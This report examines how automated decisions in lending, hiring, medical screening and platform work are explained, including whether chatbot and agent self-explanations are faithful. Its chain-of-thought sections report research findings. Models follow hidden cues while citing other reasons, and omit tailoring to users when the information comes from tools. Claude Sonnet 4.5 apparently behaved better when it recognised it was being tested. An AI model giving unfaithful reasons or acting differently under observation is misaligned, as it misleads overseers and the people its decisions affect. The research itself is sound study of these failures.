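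The FDA publishes summaries that clinicians can consult to learn how well a product works. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the summaries for 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 46.1 percent gave detailed results of performance studies, 3.6 percent reported participants' race or ethnicity, and 81.6 percent did not report their age. A doctor cannot tell from most of these summaries whether the manufacturer tested the device on people like their patient, although manufacturers may have given more information to the FDA or to hospitals that bought the devices.

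### Hiring and platform work

A rejected job applicant often learns even less. A typical email thanks the candidate and says the employer is proceeding with others, without mentioning whether software ranked the application or whether anybody read it. Private employers in the United States generally do not have to give a reason. In the EU, a candidate can request an explanation under the GDPR if the rejection was solely automated, but the email may not disclose that it was.

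Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers using certain automated hiring tools to notify candidates in advance and publish a summary of a bias audit. The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses, but the employer does not have to explain a rejection.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for these documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The missing documents do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Candidates therefore cannot tell whether an employer without these documents is exempt or ignoring the law. The audits also compare results only by sex, race and ethnicity, so they would not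 have helped Kyle Behm, the applicant with bipolar disorder.

Platform workers can lose their income through a similarly brief message. Uber accused several drivers of fraud and deactivated their accounts without giving them the details. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered the company to explain the decisions. The court considered the human review Uber described little more than symbolic. The Dutch regulator's 2026 fine was also partly for telling drivers too little.

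EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to apply a directive that requires platforms to give workers written reasons for suspending or closing their accounts, no later than the day the decision takes effect. Platforms must also review the decision if the worker asks. Both duties apply even when software only supported the decision, so a platform cannot avoid them by having an employee approve each deactivation. Workers will benefit only if the reasons are specific. A driver accused of "fraudulent activity", for example, needs to know which trips looked suspicious in order to answer the charge.

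### Why companies say so little

*AI Transparency in Practice*, a Mozilla report (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023), draws on a survey of 52 people who build AI systems and interviews with seven. All of them worked on transparency. Some feared that disclosing more would expose intellectual property or help people game their systems.

Trade secrecy is a weak justification for refusing to give one applicant a few specific reasons for a decision, because those reasons reveal very little about a model with hundreds of features. SCHUFA once claimed such secrecy but now publishes the points for its new score, which it still sells to lenders. The case for secrecy is stronger when a company lets people query a model without limit. The CJEU requires courts and authorities to weigh the interests case by case, which allows for this difference.

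The risk of gaming depends on the system. One of Mozilla's respondents, who worked on fraud detection, did not want to teach fraudsters how the company catches them. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) similarly argues that, for access to computer systems, a full list of reasons can help an attacker probe the rules. For welfare benefits, it argues that the balance favours full disclosure, because an applicant who hears about only one of three problems may fix it, reapply and be refused again.

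Most lending decisions resemble the benefits case. An applicant who pays down a card to improve a score also owes less money, and Experian's *What Is an Adverse Action Letter?* recommends doing so. Explaining a decision is riskier for the lender if its model uses something applicants can change without becoming more likely to repay, such as the type of phone they apply from, but that is also a reason to reconsider using it. Uber faces both situations. Explaining how it detects fraud might help dishonest drivers, but telling a driver which low ratings led to a deactivation would not.

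Companies may also worry that a specific reason will become evidence in a lawsuit. This is a rational concern for an employer with no duty to explain a rejection, because a rejected candidate could argue that the stated reason was a pretext for discrimination. In American lending, however, withholding specific reasons also carries legal risk. Massachusetts pursued Earnest partly because its reasons were allegedly inaccurate or not specific, and federal examiners look for the same faults. This suggests that fear of liability leads companies to withhold reasons mainly where the law allows it. Similarly, Mozilla's respondents ranked legal compliance among their weakest motives for working on transparency, and one said that management would insist on transparency only if it became mandatory. They answered before the EU adopted the AI Act.

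Some evidence supports the argument that people have no patience for longer explanations. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 8,860 British adults in which participants who received more information about how a credit algorithm worked felt more confident but, on average, judged its decisions less well. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) compares reason codes with counterfactuals in a task about reapplying for internships. Participants succeeded at similar rates with both, even though they liked reason codes least.

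These results support short explanations but not vague ones. "Reduce your card balance to half your limit" has as many words as "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others", the phrase on the CFPB's form.

Some companies may also say little because they know little more. Of the 19 Mozilla respondents who said whether they trusted their tools' explanations, none trusted them fully and 63 percent distrusted them outright. The sample is small, but the car lenders also had not validated their reasons, and Earnest's staff allegedly had to guess at theirs. A company in this position could not confirm that a longer letter was accurate.

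### The products compared

The table compares what people usually see with what the law requires and what researchers would accept as a faithful explanation. Credit notices come closest to meeting both standards. The law does not require an individual explanation for medical screening or most American hiring.

| Product | What the law asks | What would count as faithful | What people usually see |
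|---|---|---|---|
| Credit refusal, US | Accurate principal reasons | Factors that pass a stated test on the lender's model, against a stated reference profile | Up to about four standard phrases, without amounts or directions |
| Advertisement, EU | Main parameters that determined who sees it | The platform's own reasons for choosing this user, as well as the advertiser's | In the US audit, mostly generic details such as age and country |
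| Feed, EU | Main parameters, in the terms and conditions | Signals that changed the ranking of a particular post | General descriptions of signals |
| Retinopathy screening, US | Evidence that the device is safe and effective | Signs in the image that changed the result | A result and a recommendation |
| Job rejection, New York City | Advance notice and a published bias audit | Features that changed the candidate's score or rank | Usually a standard email |
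| Account deactivation, EU | Written reasons by the day it takes effect | The events and rules that triggered the decision | In the Uber cases, a general accusation of fraud |

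## How chatbots and AI agents explain themselves

Users can ask a chatbot, unlike a scorecard, why it gave an answer, and it will usually reply in fluent prose. The language model writes this reply as it writes all its text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so the reply can be convincing even if it does not match what produced the answer.

### Why methods for tables of features fit poorly

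A credit model uses a fixed list of features, and SHAP gives each one a share of the score. A language model processes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If a bank pasted the applicant's whole file into a prompt, SHAP could give every token a number, but the bank could not cite a fragment of the word "delinquency" as a reason in its letter to the applicant. SHAP also has to fill in absent features, which is harder with text. It cannot take the hundredth token from an approved profile, because that token may be about something else, and deleting tokens leaves broken sentences unlike the model's usual input.

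The Shapley formula also divides up a single number, whereas a language model writes a long sequence of tokens, each dependent on the earlier ones. Most products choose tokens partly at random, so the same file might lead to a refusal on one run and an approval on the next. A bank could partly address these problems by treating each entry in the file as a feature and measuring how often the model refuses. That works for a yes-or-no decision about a structured file, but not for an open-ended conversation.

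A readable model is rarely an alternative, since nobody knows how to make large language models interpretable by design, as Moshkovitz and colleagues note.

### Language models that only write the letter

A lender can avoid most of these problems by letting an ordinary credit model decide and using a language model only to put that model's SHAP values into words. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) tested language models both at putting an existing ranking of features into words and at working out the ranking themselves. It concludes that they are suited to describing an existing ranking, which an auditor can check, but should not replace methods such as SHAP.

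The translation can still include invented reasons, and *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that these may persuade people more than the correct ones. Developers try to prevent such inventions by giving the language model only the few most important features, forbidding it to make up numbers and having it always choose the most likely next word.

A letter with no false statements can still leave out different things for different people. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* compared letters about different social groups, and also compared letters written with the applicant's race or gender disclosed to letters written with it withheld. It found 34 statistically significant differences in what the letters mentioned, although some reflected differences in the applicants' data.

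### What the companies show

Leading chatbots now use reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. According to the developer documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, users see either a rewritten summary of these steps or nothing, although they might expect to read the steps themselves as an explanation.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes, but current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 leave the summary out by default. If someone asks one of these models to reproduce its reasoning in the answer, the system may refuse.

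OpenAI similarly withholds GPT-6.2's raw reasoning and provides a summary only if the developer opts in. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model answers that Paris is the capital of France. According to the summary, it considered adding a hint of the city's charm but decided to be direct. OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, return the full reasoning, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers not to show it to end users.

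Google's *Gemini thinking* also describes summaries as the only readable form of the reasoning, and Google leaves them off by default. The Japanese edition, *Gemini の思考*, adds that a summary may be empty, for example when the model did too little reasoning.

These rules apply to companies that build products on the models. If a bank runs a chatbot on one of these models, the bank decides whether its customers see the summary.

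The companies give several reasons for hiding their models' raw reasoning. Anthropic says summaries prevent misuse, and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety. OpenAI also restricts how developers can reuse hidden reasoning, partly to guard against distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. When Google replaced raw reasoning with summaries, its product manager Logan Kilpatrick said very few users of the Gemini app read the raw text, according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. Developers objected to the change because they had used the raw reasoning to find errors.

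A reasoning summary can be wrong because it differs from the chain of thought, or because the chain of thought itself does not reflect what produced the answer. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but outsiders cannot check this without the original chain of thought.

### What agents record

AI agents carry out tasks with tools, such as a search engine or a code editor, and users often see a running commentary on the work. Anthropic is testing short progress updates between actions. One example reports that the agent has found why an expired login token never refreshes and is editing a file to fix it. OpenAI labels such messages "commentary", which distinguishes them from the final answer.

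The model writes these updates itself, so they have the same weakness as its other explanations. A log of actions is better evidence when ordinary software records each tool the agent used, what it sent and what came back. Such a log could prove that a bank's agent opened the applicant's credit file and received an entry about a delinquency, but not that the delinquency led to the refusal.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a fuller record called decision–action lineage. It follows a case from the source data through retrieval, inference, recommendation and decision to the action and its effects, with an entry whenever one agent hands work to another. If the delinquency belonged to someone else, this record could show where it entered the case, even if nobody could explain the model.

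### Whether stated reasoning names what mattered

Researchers test a model's stated reasoning by adding a cue to the prompt, such as a hint at the answer. They check whether the answer changes and, if it does, whether the stated reasoning mentions the cue. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises the early results. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models often followed hidden cues and then gave other reasons for their answers. Yanda Chen and colleagues later found that reasoning models also rarely revealed hints they had used.

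*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes how a model's written reasoning can fail to reflect how it reached its answer. In faithful reasoning, information passes from the prompt into the written steps and from there to the answer. But the model can still read the prompt while it writes the answer, so information can bypass the steps. The steps may then look sensible without having affected the answer.

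Hiding the reasoning makes omissions more common. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an open-weight model's answer.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who saw only the answer would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of cases. The study used keywords to identify mentions of the hint, so some of the mentions may not have been admissions that the hint affected the answer.

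*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test. The researchers gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and asked questions where those preferences might matter. One question was about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. When an answer followed the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

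All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the information came from a tool, such as an email search, than when the same text was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed it by at most 7 points. Another language model judged the transcripts, and a second judge's results showed the same pattern but different absolute rates. The lower rate with tools is a bad sign for a bank whose agent would use them to collect an applicant's records.

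Other experiments have tested lending and hiring directly. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used facts about the applicants as cues. Its software proposed facts that might matter, created pairs of applications that differed in one of them, and tested whether the decisions that changed mostly changed in the same direction. It then checked whether the model had cited that fact as a reason.

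On 2,500 synthetic loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved people described as members of a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 93 more approvals. It cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one but decided that good credit outweighed it in the other. In hiring, several models favoured women by about 3 to 5 points, usually without saying so.

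These effects are small, the models are from 2025, and in many other cases the models did cite the fact being tested. But a reason given for both an approval and a refusal cannot explain the difference between them, and an applicant who saw only the refusal couldn't tell that the same reason had accompanied an approval.

### The case for self-explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that tests with planted cues look only for failures. They asked instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other models then predicted their answers for people who differed in one or two respects, with and without the explanation. The measure is

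Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors that an explanation removes, so raising accuracy from 80 to 86 percent is a gain of 0.3. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

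However, 5 to 15 percent of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that the car was heading towards four women, the model steered it into the men.

These results are compatible with the cue experiments. An explanation that names income and debt will predict most loan decisions, even if it omits a religious bias that affects a few. That may be good enough for an engineer who wants a general idea of the model, but it is much less useful to an applicant affected by the bias.

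### Asking "why did you say that?"

When a user asks a model to explain an earlier answer, the model writes a new text based on the conversation so far, which may not include its earlier reasoning. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 had no access to the reasoning from previous turns, so they had to explain their answers without it. Newer ones usually have access, but this helps only if the reasoning accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

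A user can ask a model what would have changed its answer, then test the reply. According to *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models are better at suggesting edits that change their decisions. Showing a model how to give human-like reasons made its suggested edits smaller and more like those people suggest, but less faithful.

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested a reason that lenders and employers often give for a rejection, which is that something is missing. Small open models answered quiz questions by choosing between short profiles, then said what a rejected profile lacked. About 32 percent of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the fact. When the complaint was true, Rastogi added the missing fact and asked again. In one group of three models, this changed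 the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but a second group showed no clear effect. A bank should therefore at least check the file before telling an applicant that proof of income is missing.

### Citations

Chatbots that search the web or a company's files often attach citations to their sentences. The reader can check a cited claim without knowing anything about the model. If a bank's system linked "past delinquency" to the right entry in the credit file, an applicant could quickly spot a debt that belonged to someone else.

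Chatbots often cite sources that do not fully support their statements. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) found that 74.5 percent of the citations in four early products supported the sentence they were attached to, and that citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of sentences. In a 2025 study of medical questions, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues found that about 30 percent of the statements by GPT-4o with web search were not supported by the sources it cited. Companies have since replaced these models, so current error rates may be quite different.

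A correct citation shows that a page supports a sentence, but not that the model used the page to write it. A model can write something it learned in training and then find a page that agrees. Rastogi mentions ALCE, which tests whether a cited passage supports a statement, and ContextCite, which identifies the passages the model used to write it. For most readers, it matters more whether the passage supports the statement, but an applicant who wants to know why a bank refused them a loan needs to know what the model used.

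### What developers learn from inside the model

Developers have access to a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while it processes text. They report some of what they learn in system cards, public reports on a model's abilities and risks. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 for internal patterns associated with recognising an artificial test. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in certain tests, which suggested that it behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Mayne and colleagues point out that Anthropic conceded in the same card that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

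Such work can help a company decide whether to release a model or train it further. It does not explain why a bank refused a particular applicant, because that decision also depends on the bank's instructions to the model and the applicant's file. A bank that rents a model over the internet also cannot see the model's activations.

Access to a model's activations might not be enough to explain its behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, who work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, tested three tools that turn activations into readable descriptions (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026). They asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and none of the tools improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6 percent of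 the edits that changed the behaviour. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a hidden behaviour into the model.

Karvonen and colleagues found causes more directly by editing prompts and running them again. One model misread the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After they renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. A full investigation costs about one to two dollars, and a bank could run one without access to the model's internals.

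### Whether the model's own account satisfies the law

Suppose the bank gives the applicant's file to a language model, which recommends refusal and cites the delinquency. The bank could not safely copy that reason into its letter. American notices and explanations under Article 15 of the GDPR must both reflect how the lender actually reached the decision, and the model's explanation may not. It could give a harmless reason when the recommendation was actually based on a protected characteristic, even if no one at the bank intended to discriminate or hide the real reason.

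The bank can test the model's explanation by changing the file and running the model again. Suppose the model refuses the applicant in 28 of 30 runs with the original file, 27 of 30 with the delinquency removed, and 4 of 30 with lower credit use. The refusal would then hardly depend on the delinquency, and a notice that gave it as the only reason would be hard to defend. The bank would still have to choose a reference profile and a measure of faithfulness, as it would with SHAP.

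It should also test facts the model did not mention. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) has a suitable design for mortgages. It gives a language model pairs of real applications that differ only in the income level and minority share of the neighbourhood, then examines the decisions and the stated reasons. In some versions, the prompt tells the model to ignore the neighbourhood's make-up. A lender that relied on such an instruction would need this kind of test to know whether it worked.

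The same objection applies to an employer in the EU when software alone rejects a candidate. If a recruiter made the final choice, Article 86 of the AI Act, once it applies, may require the employer to disclose only the model's recommendation and what the recruiter did with it. Most American employers do not have to give candidates reasons, so they have little legal incentive to check the model's explanation.

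### The duty and the evidence

An organisation may have to explain an automated decision without having the evidence to support its explanation. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot) describes automated decisions as chains of models, data sources, business rules and human actions, which several companies may control. When a bank refuses a loan, a software supplier may have written the prompt, and a third company may run the model and decide when to update it.

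According to Jankov and Piernot, businesses often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, retrieved documents, settings or thresholds that shaped the result. If a bank refuses an application and the applicant complains six months later, the bank may rerun the file on a model that has since changed. The rerun would show how the new model handles the application, which may not explain the original refusal.

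Saving everything the service returns would only partly solve this. Anthropic and Google return an encrypted copy of the reasoning, and OpenAI does so in some configurations. The bank can store this copy and send it back to continue a conversation, but cannot read it. If the bank claimed a trade secret, it would have nothing readable to submit to the data protection authority. The authority would have to ask the model's developer, which may be in another country and may not have kept the original.

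The bank can do more before the decision than after a complaint. It can require its suppliers by contract to keep a fixed model version available and to give notice of changes. It can also run its tests on the day of the refusal and store the results with the prompt, the file and the settings. If a supplier refuses these contract terms, the bank must still give the applicant the same explanation, which is a good reason not to let that supplier's model decide on loans.

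## What experiments with developers and users show

Even when a company knows why its model produced a result, somebody has to explain the reason to the person affected. Software developers often do this, though few have learned to write for the public. Several experiments have tested what developers write, and many more have tested how people respond to explanations.

### What developers write

Nahar and colleagues ran two experiments with 194 students in a graduate course on software engineering and machine learning. Most students in the course had practical experience, and 29 percent had worked in industry as data scientists or software engineers. The task concerned a cheap device that nurses or volunteers would use to screen people for diabetic retinopathy at mobile clinics or in patients' homes. The device grades the disease from 0 to 4 based on a photograph of the eye and the patient's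 age and gender.

Each participant received a trained model and about eight hours of work. They had to write a global explanation of the product, such as a handbook, and an individual explanation of one diagnosis, such as a printed handout. They had attended lectures and a lab session on explanation methods, but nobody had taught them about the disease or about talking to patients.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 124 people to one of six versions of a policy on explanations. The policy was either short or long, and it stated one of two purposes (helping people work with AI or preserving their dignity) or none. The short policy was one sentence from the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The long policy added specific requirements, such as disclosing which personal data the device used and writing at an eighth-grade reading level (about age 13). Participants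 assessed their own compliance, which did not affect their grades.

The policy's length and purpose made little difference. Participants usually reported the model's accuracy, even when their policy did not require it. They rarely named the organisation responsible for the device, although every version of the policy required this. Many claimed to have complied when they clearly had not. Each group had only 17 to 26 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

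In the second experiment, all 70 participants received the long policy, and their grades depended on following it. Compliance rose on almost every requirement, but only 47 percent explained how to report misuse or harm, and 20 percent disclosed the personal data used.

The quality of the explanations hardly improved. The table gives the faults that the researchers found across both experiments.

| Fault | How common | Example |
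|---|---|---|
| Even an expert could not interpret it, or it was technically wrong | 7% of individual and 12% of global explanations | SHAP values for the top row of pixels, printed as a list of numbers |
| Readers would need to know machine learning | 88% of all explanations | Terms such as "confusion matrix" |
| Patients would need medical knowledge | 22% of individual explanations | Terms such as "microaneurysms" |
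| It ignored how people would use the device | 66% of all explanations | Accuracy figures for different groups, without advice on which patients need extra care |

Enforcement significantly reduced only the last fault, mainly in the handbooks. To comply, participants had to write about risks and reporting, not just the model.

Almost all the individual explanations in the first experiment highlighted parts of the eye image, usually with Anchors, LIME or SHAP, but nearly half did not say what the highlighted areas meant. A patient could see which parts of the image affected the result without learning whether to see a doctor. One of the better handouts listed the patient's details and diagnosis, then gave a summary that began, "Your eye scan shows proliferative diabetic retinopathy, a serious condition". It warned that the disease could cause blindness and told the patient to see a specialist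 urgently.

Only four individual explanations met the eighth-grade standard, but that test was probably too strict. The formula counts syllables and words per sentence, so any text that names the disease scores as harder to read. Even the summary in that better handout scores at about eleventh grade. The jargon is stronger evidence of a problem, although the researchers judged it themselves and did not test the explanations on nurses or patients.

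The effect of enforcement is also uncertain, because the students in the second experiment came from a different semester and were told who their readers would be, and either change could have affected the results. A company making a real device could also consult doctors and designers, which the students could not do. The experiments do show that a policy and a short technical course are not enough to make developers write well for patients.

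Nahar and colleagues suggest training developers the way medical schools train doctors, who practise on people playing patients. A bank could similarly ask a few customers to read a draft refusal letter and say what they would do next.

According to Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation User Interfaces*, designers of explanation methods often treat how explanations are presented as secondary, and most work in the field relies on researchers' intuitions about what makes an explanation good.

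### Whether people understand more

*Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* by Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026) is the broadest recent review of experiments with users. It covers 107 papers published since 2000 and compares their findings without combining them into one estimate, so it is more useful for seeing where studies disagree than for estimating the size of any effect.

People often say that an explanation helped them understand a system. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that people said they understood and trusted the AI more when visual explanations came with text written by a language model. Tests of people's understanding give less consistent results. In one experiment in the review by Reinhard and colleagues, showing people a model's inner workings did not improve their understanding of it.

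*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured understanding more directly, by asking people to predict an AI's estimates of house prices. Participants saw no explanation, importance scores for each feature, a counterfactual with a single value, or a counterfactual with a range of values. Only the ranges significantly improved understanding compared with no explanation. They also made people more willing to let the AI estimate a price instead of estimating it themselves. This result gives some support to the Explanation Cards proposed by Günther and colleagues, which state how far a counterfactual holds. But the participants had not been refused anything and had no outcome to change, so the experiment does not show that ranges would help a loan applicant.

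### Whether people trust the system more

Many of the experiments that Reinhard and colleagues reviewed found that explanations increased trust, while others found no effect and a few found a decrease. When a model had low or medium accuracy, explanations sometimes reduced trust, which is a good result if the model is too unreliable to trust. A company that measures only whether trust increased could count a misleading explanation as a success.

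*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review that includes 20 papers on explainability, reports that offering several types of explanation at once increased mental effort. In some studies, people worked more slowly or trusted the system no more than before.

### Whether joint decisions improve

A loan officer who sees a model's recommendation might decide better with an explanation than without one. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people chose between options, such as whether a review was genuine. The measure was the standardised mean difference:

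SMD = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how much people's accuracy varies, so the measure puts different tasks on the same scale.

People who received AI predictions with explanations did considerably better than people who worked alone, with a difference of 0.52. But most of that gain came from the predictions. Compared with people who saw only the predictions, the difference was 0.09 (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If accuracy follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would beat a randomly chosen person with only predictions about 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if explanations made no difference.

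Even that small benefit may be an overestimate. In the comparison with predictions alone, the difference was 0.28 in studies at high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05, which was not statistically significant, in those at low risk. After Haag removed the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. The effects of similar examples, feature attributions and counterfactuals did not differ significantly.

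These are averages, and explanations clearly help with some tasks. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) asked 4,302 people without medical training to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and found that explanations improved their performance. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* suggests that an explanation helps mainly when it lets people check whether the answer is right. A loan officer can check a delinquency cited in an explanation against the credit file, but cannot check a predicted default until the loan has run for some time.

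Adding a person does not guarantee a better decision either. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Whether the AI provided explanations did not account for the differences between studies.

### Whether people spot wrong outputs

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an AI system's incorrect output, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. An explanation can increase over-reliance while improving average accuracy. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a person who cannot tell its good advice from bad accepts it 80 percent of the time. They will accept 64 correct answers and reject 4 wrong ones, making 68 good decisions. If an explanation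 persuades them to accept 95 percent of the advice, they will make 77 good decisions but accept 19 wrong answers instead of 16.

Something like this may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Written explanations increased appropriate reliance (following correct advice or overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But their effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice, so the study warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

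Reinhard and colleagues found few experiments that measured error detection. In one, counterfactuals helped people identify wrong advice. In another, people who received a lot of information about a model missed its mistakes, even when they could predict what it would do. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* cites Sargent and colleagues' meta-analysis of 89 experiments, which found that transparency generally improved performance but could increase over-reliance when the model was wrong.

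### A credit experiment

Belton and colleagues' experiment for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) comes closest to the refused applicant's situation. They asked 8,860 British adults to imagine themselves as five different credit applicants. For each applicant, participants saw the applicant's details, the decision and an explanation, then accepted or challenged the decision. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for correct answers.

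Two of the five decisions were right, an approval and a refusal. The other three were wrongful refusals:

- The algorithm had used false data, which showed a debt collection account that the applicant did not have.
- It had refused an applicant because of debt collection accounts alone, ignoring an income of £180,000 and low use of credit.
- It had failed to consider relevant facts about another applicant, including an income of £280,000.

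The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, where each item came from and the average for past applicants. The second listed only the features the algorithm used, with their importance and whether they helped or hurt. The third added sources and averages to the second, and the fourth also gave the exact rule behind the decision. The table shows the results for the first explanation and how the others differed from it in percentage points.

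| Outcome | All available data | Features used | Features, sources and averages | The same, plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments, all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Challenged the refusal based on false data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the refusal based on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
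| Knew which feature mattered most | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who learned more about the algorithm's reasoning were better at naming its most important feature but also more likely to accept refusals based on bad reasoning. Belton and colleagues suggest that these participants checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule but not whether the rule made sense. Consistent with this, adding the rule to an otherwise unchanged explanation reduced challenges to the refusal based on one feature from 71 to 59 percent.

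The first version may also have done well because it repeated facts that the algorithm had ignored, such as a high income. This may have prompted people to object, and they could then have reached the right answer without realising what had gone wrong. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether any version was better than none.

The researchers built a simple model from real credit files and counted a refusal as wrong if they predicted that the applicant would keep up with payments. A real lender might have other reasons to refuse. That possibility matters less for the false debt, which was an error by any standard.

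The high detection rate for false data is encouraging for applicants whose files contain somebody else's delinquency, but participants were given both the applicant's true details and the algorithm's data and only had to compare them. An American refusal notice may mention a delinquency without identifying the debt, so the applicant would have to request the credit file to make the same comparison.

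Belton and colleagues did not test whether people knew what to do after a refusal. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos came closer to testing this in their internship experiment, and found no clear advantage for counterfactuals over reason codes. Neither team followed people through a real second application.

### What people say they want

Nahar and colleagues report that end users tend to want practical facts, such as which data a system used, more than technical explanations. Yet nearly all the developers in the retinopathy experiments explained the model's behaviour in technical terms, while few disclosed the personal data it used or named an organisation to contact. The clinicians Nahar and colleagues consulted preferred a short handout with the result, the next step and a number to call with questions.

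The FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, a survey of 5,026 British consumers in April 2026, found a similar interest in protection. Respondents could choose up to three things that would make them more likely to use AI to manage their money.

| What would make people more likely to use AI | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Clear rules protecting them if something went wrong | 32% |
| A proven record of accuracy and reliability | 30% |
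| Being able to opt out or speak to a person at any point | 22% |
| Understanding how it makes decisions and what it does with their data | 21% |
| Recommendations that are clearly explained and easy to understand | 12% |
| None of the options offered | 24% |

People do care about explanations. In the same survey, 55 percent were highly concerned that AI would make it harder to understand decisions about their finances. But more respondents worried about misuse of their data (68 percent) or being left without protection (67 percent). The survey asked about tools people might choose to use, but someone a bank has just turned down may care much more about the reasons.

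Asking people what they want is also a limited way to design explanations. In the credit experiment, the group that saw the list of available data was best at judging the decisions, yet only 62 percent of them said they had enough information, compared with 74 to 78 percent in the other groups. A bank that chose its letter by customer satisfaction would probably have picked one of the versions that made people worse at finding errors.

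There is less conflict over the other things people ask for. Telling an applicant that software was involved, showing them their data and giving them a person to contact would not require a perfect explanation of the model, and would help the applicant find a false entry and get it corrected.

### How laboratory tasks differ from real decisions

Most of the experiments reviewed by Reinhard and colleagues took place online, and many used mock-ups instead of working AI systems. Mock-ups let researchers control when the AI is wrong, but they can make errors unusually common. In the credit experiment, three of the four refusals were wrong, and the researchers had told participants to expect mistakes. A loan officer who sees one bad recommendation a week may be much less alert than those participants.

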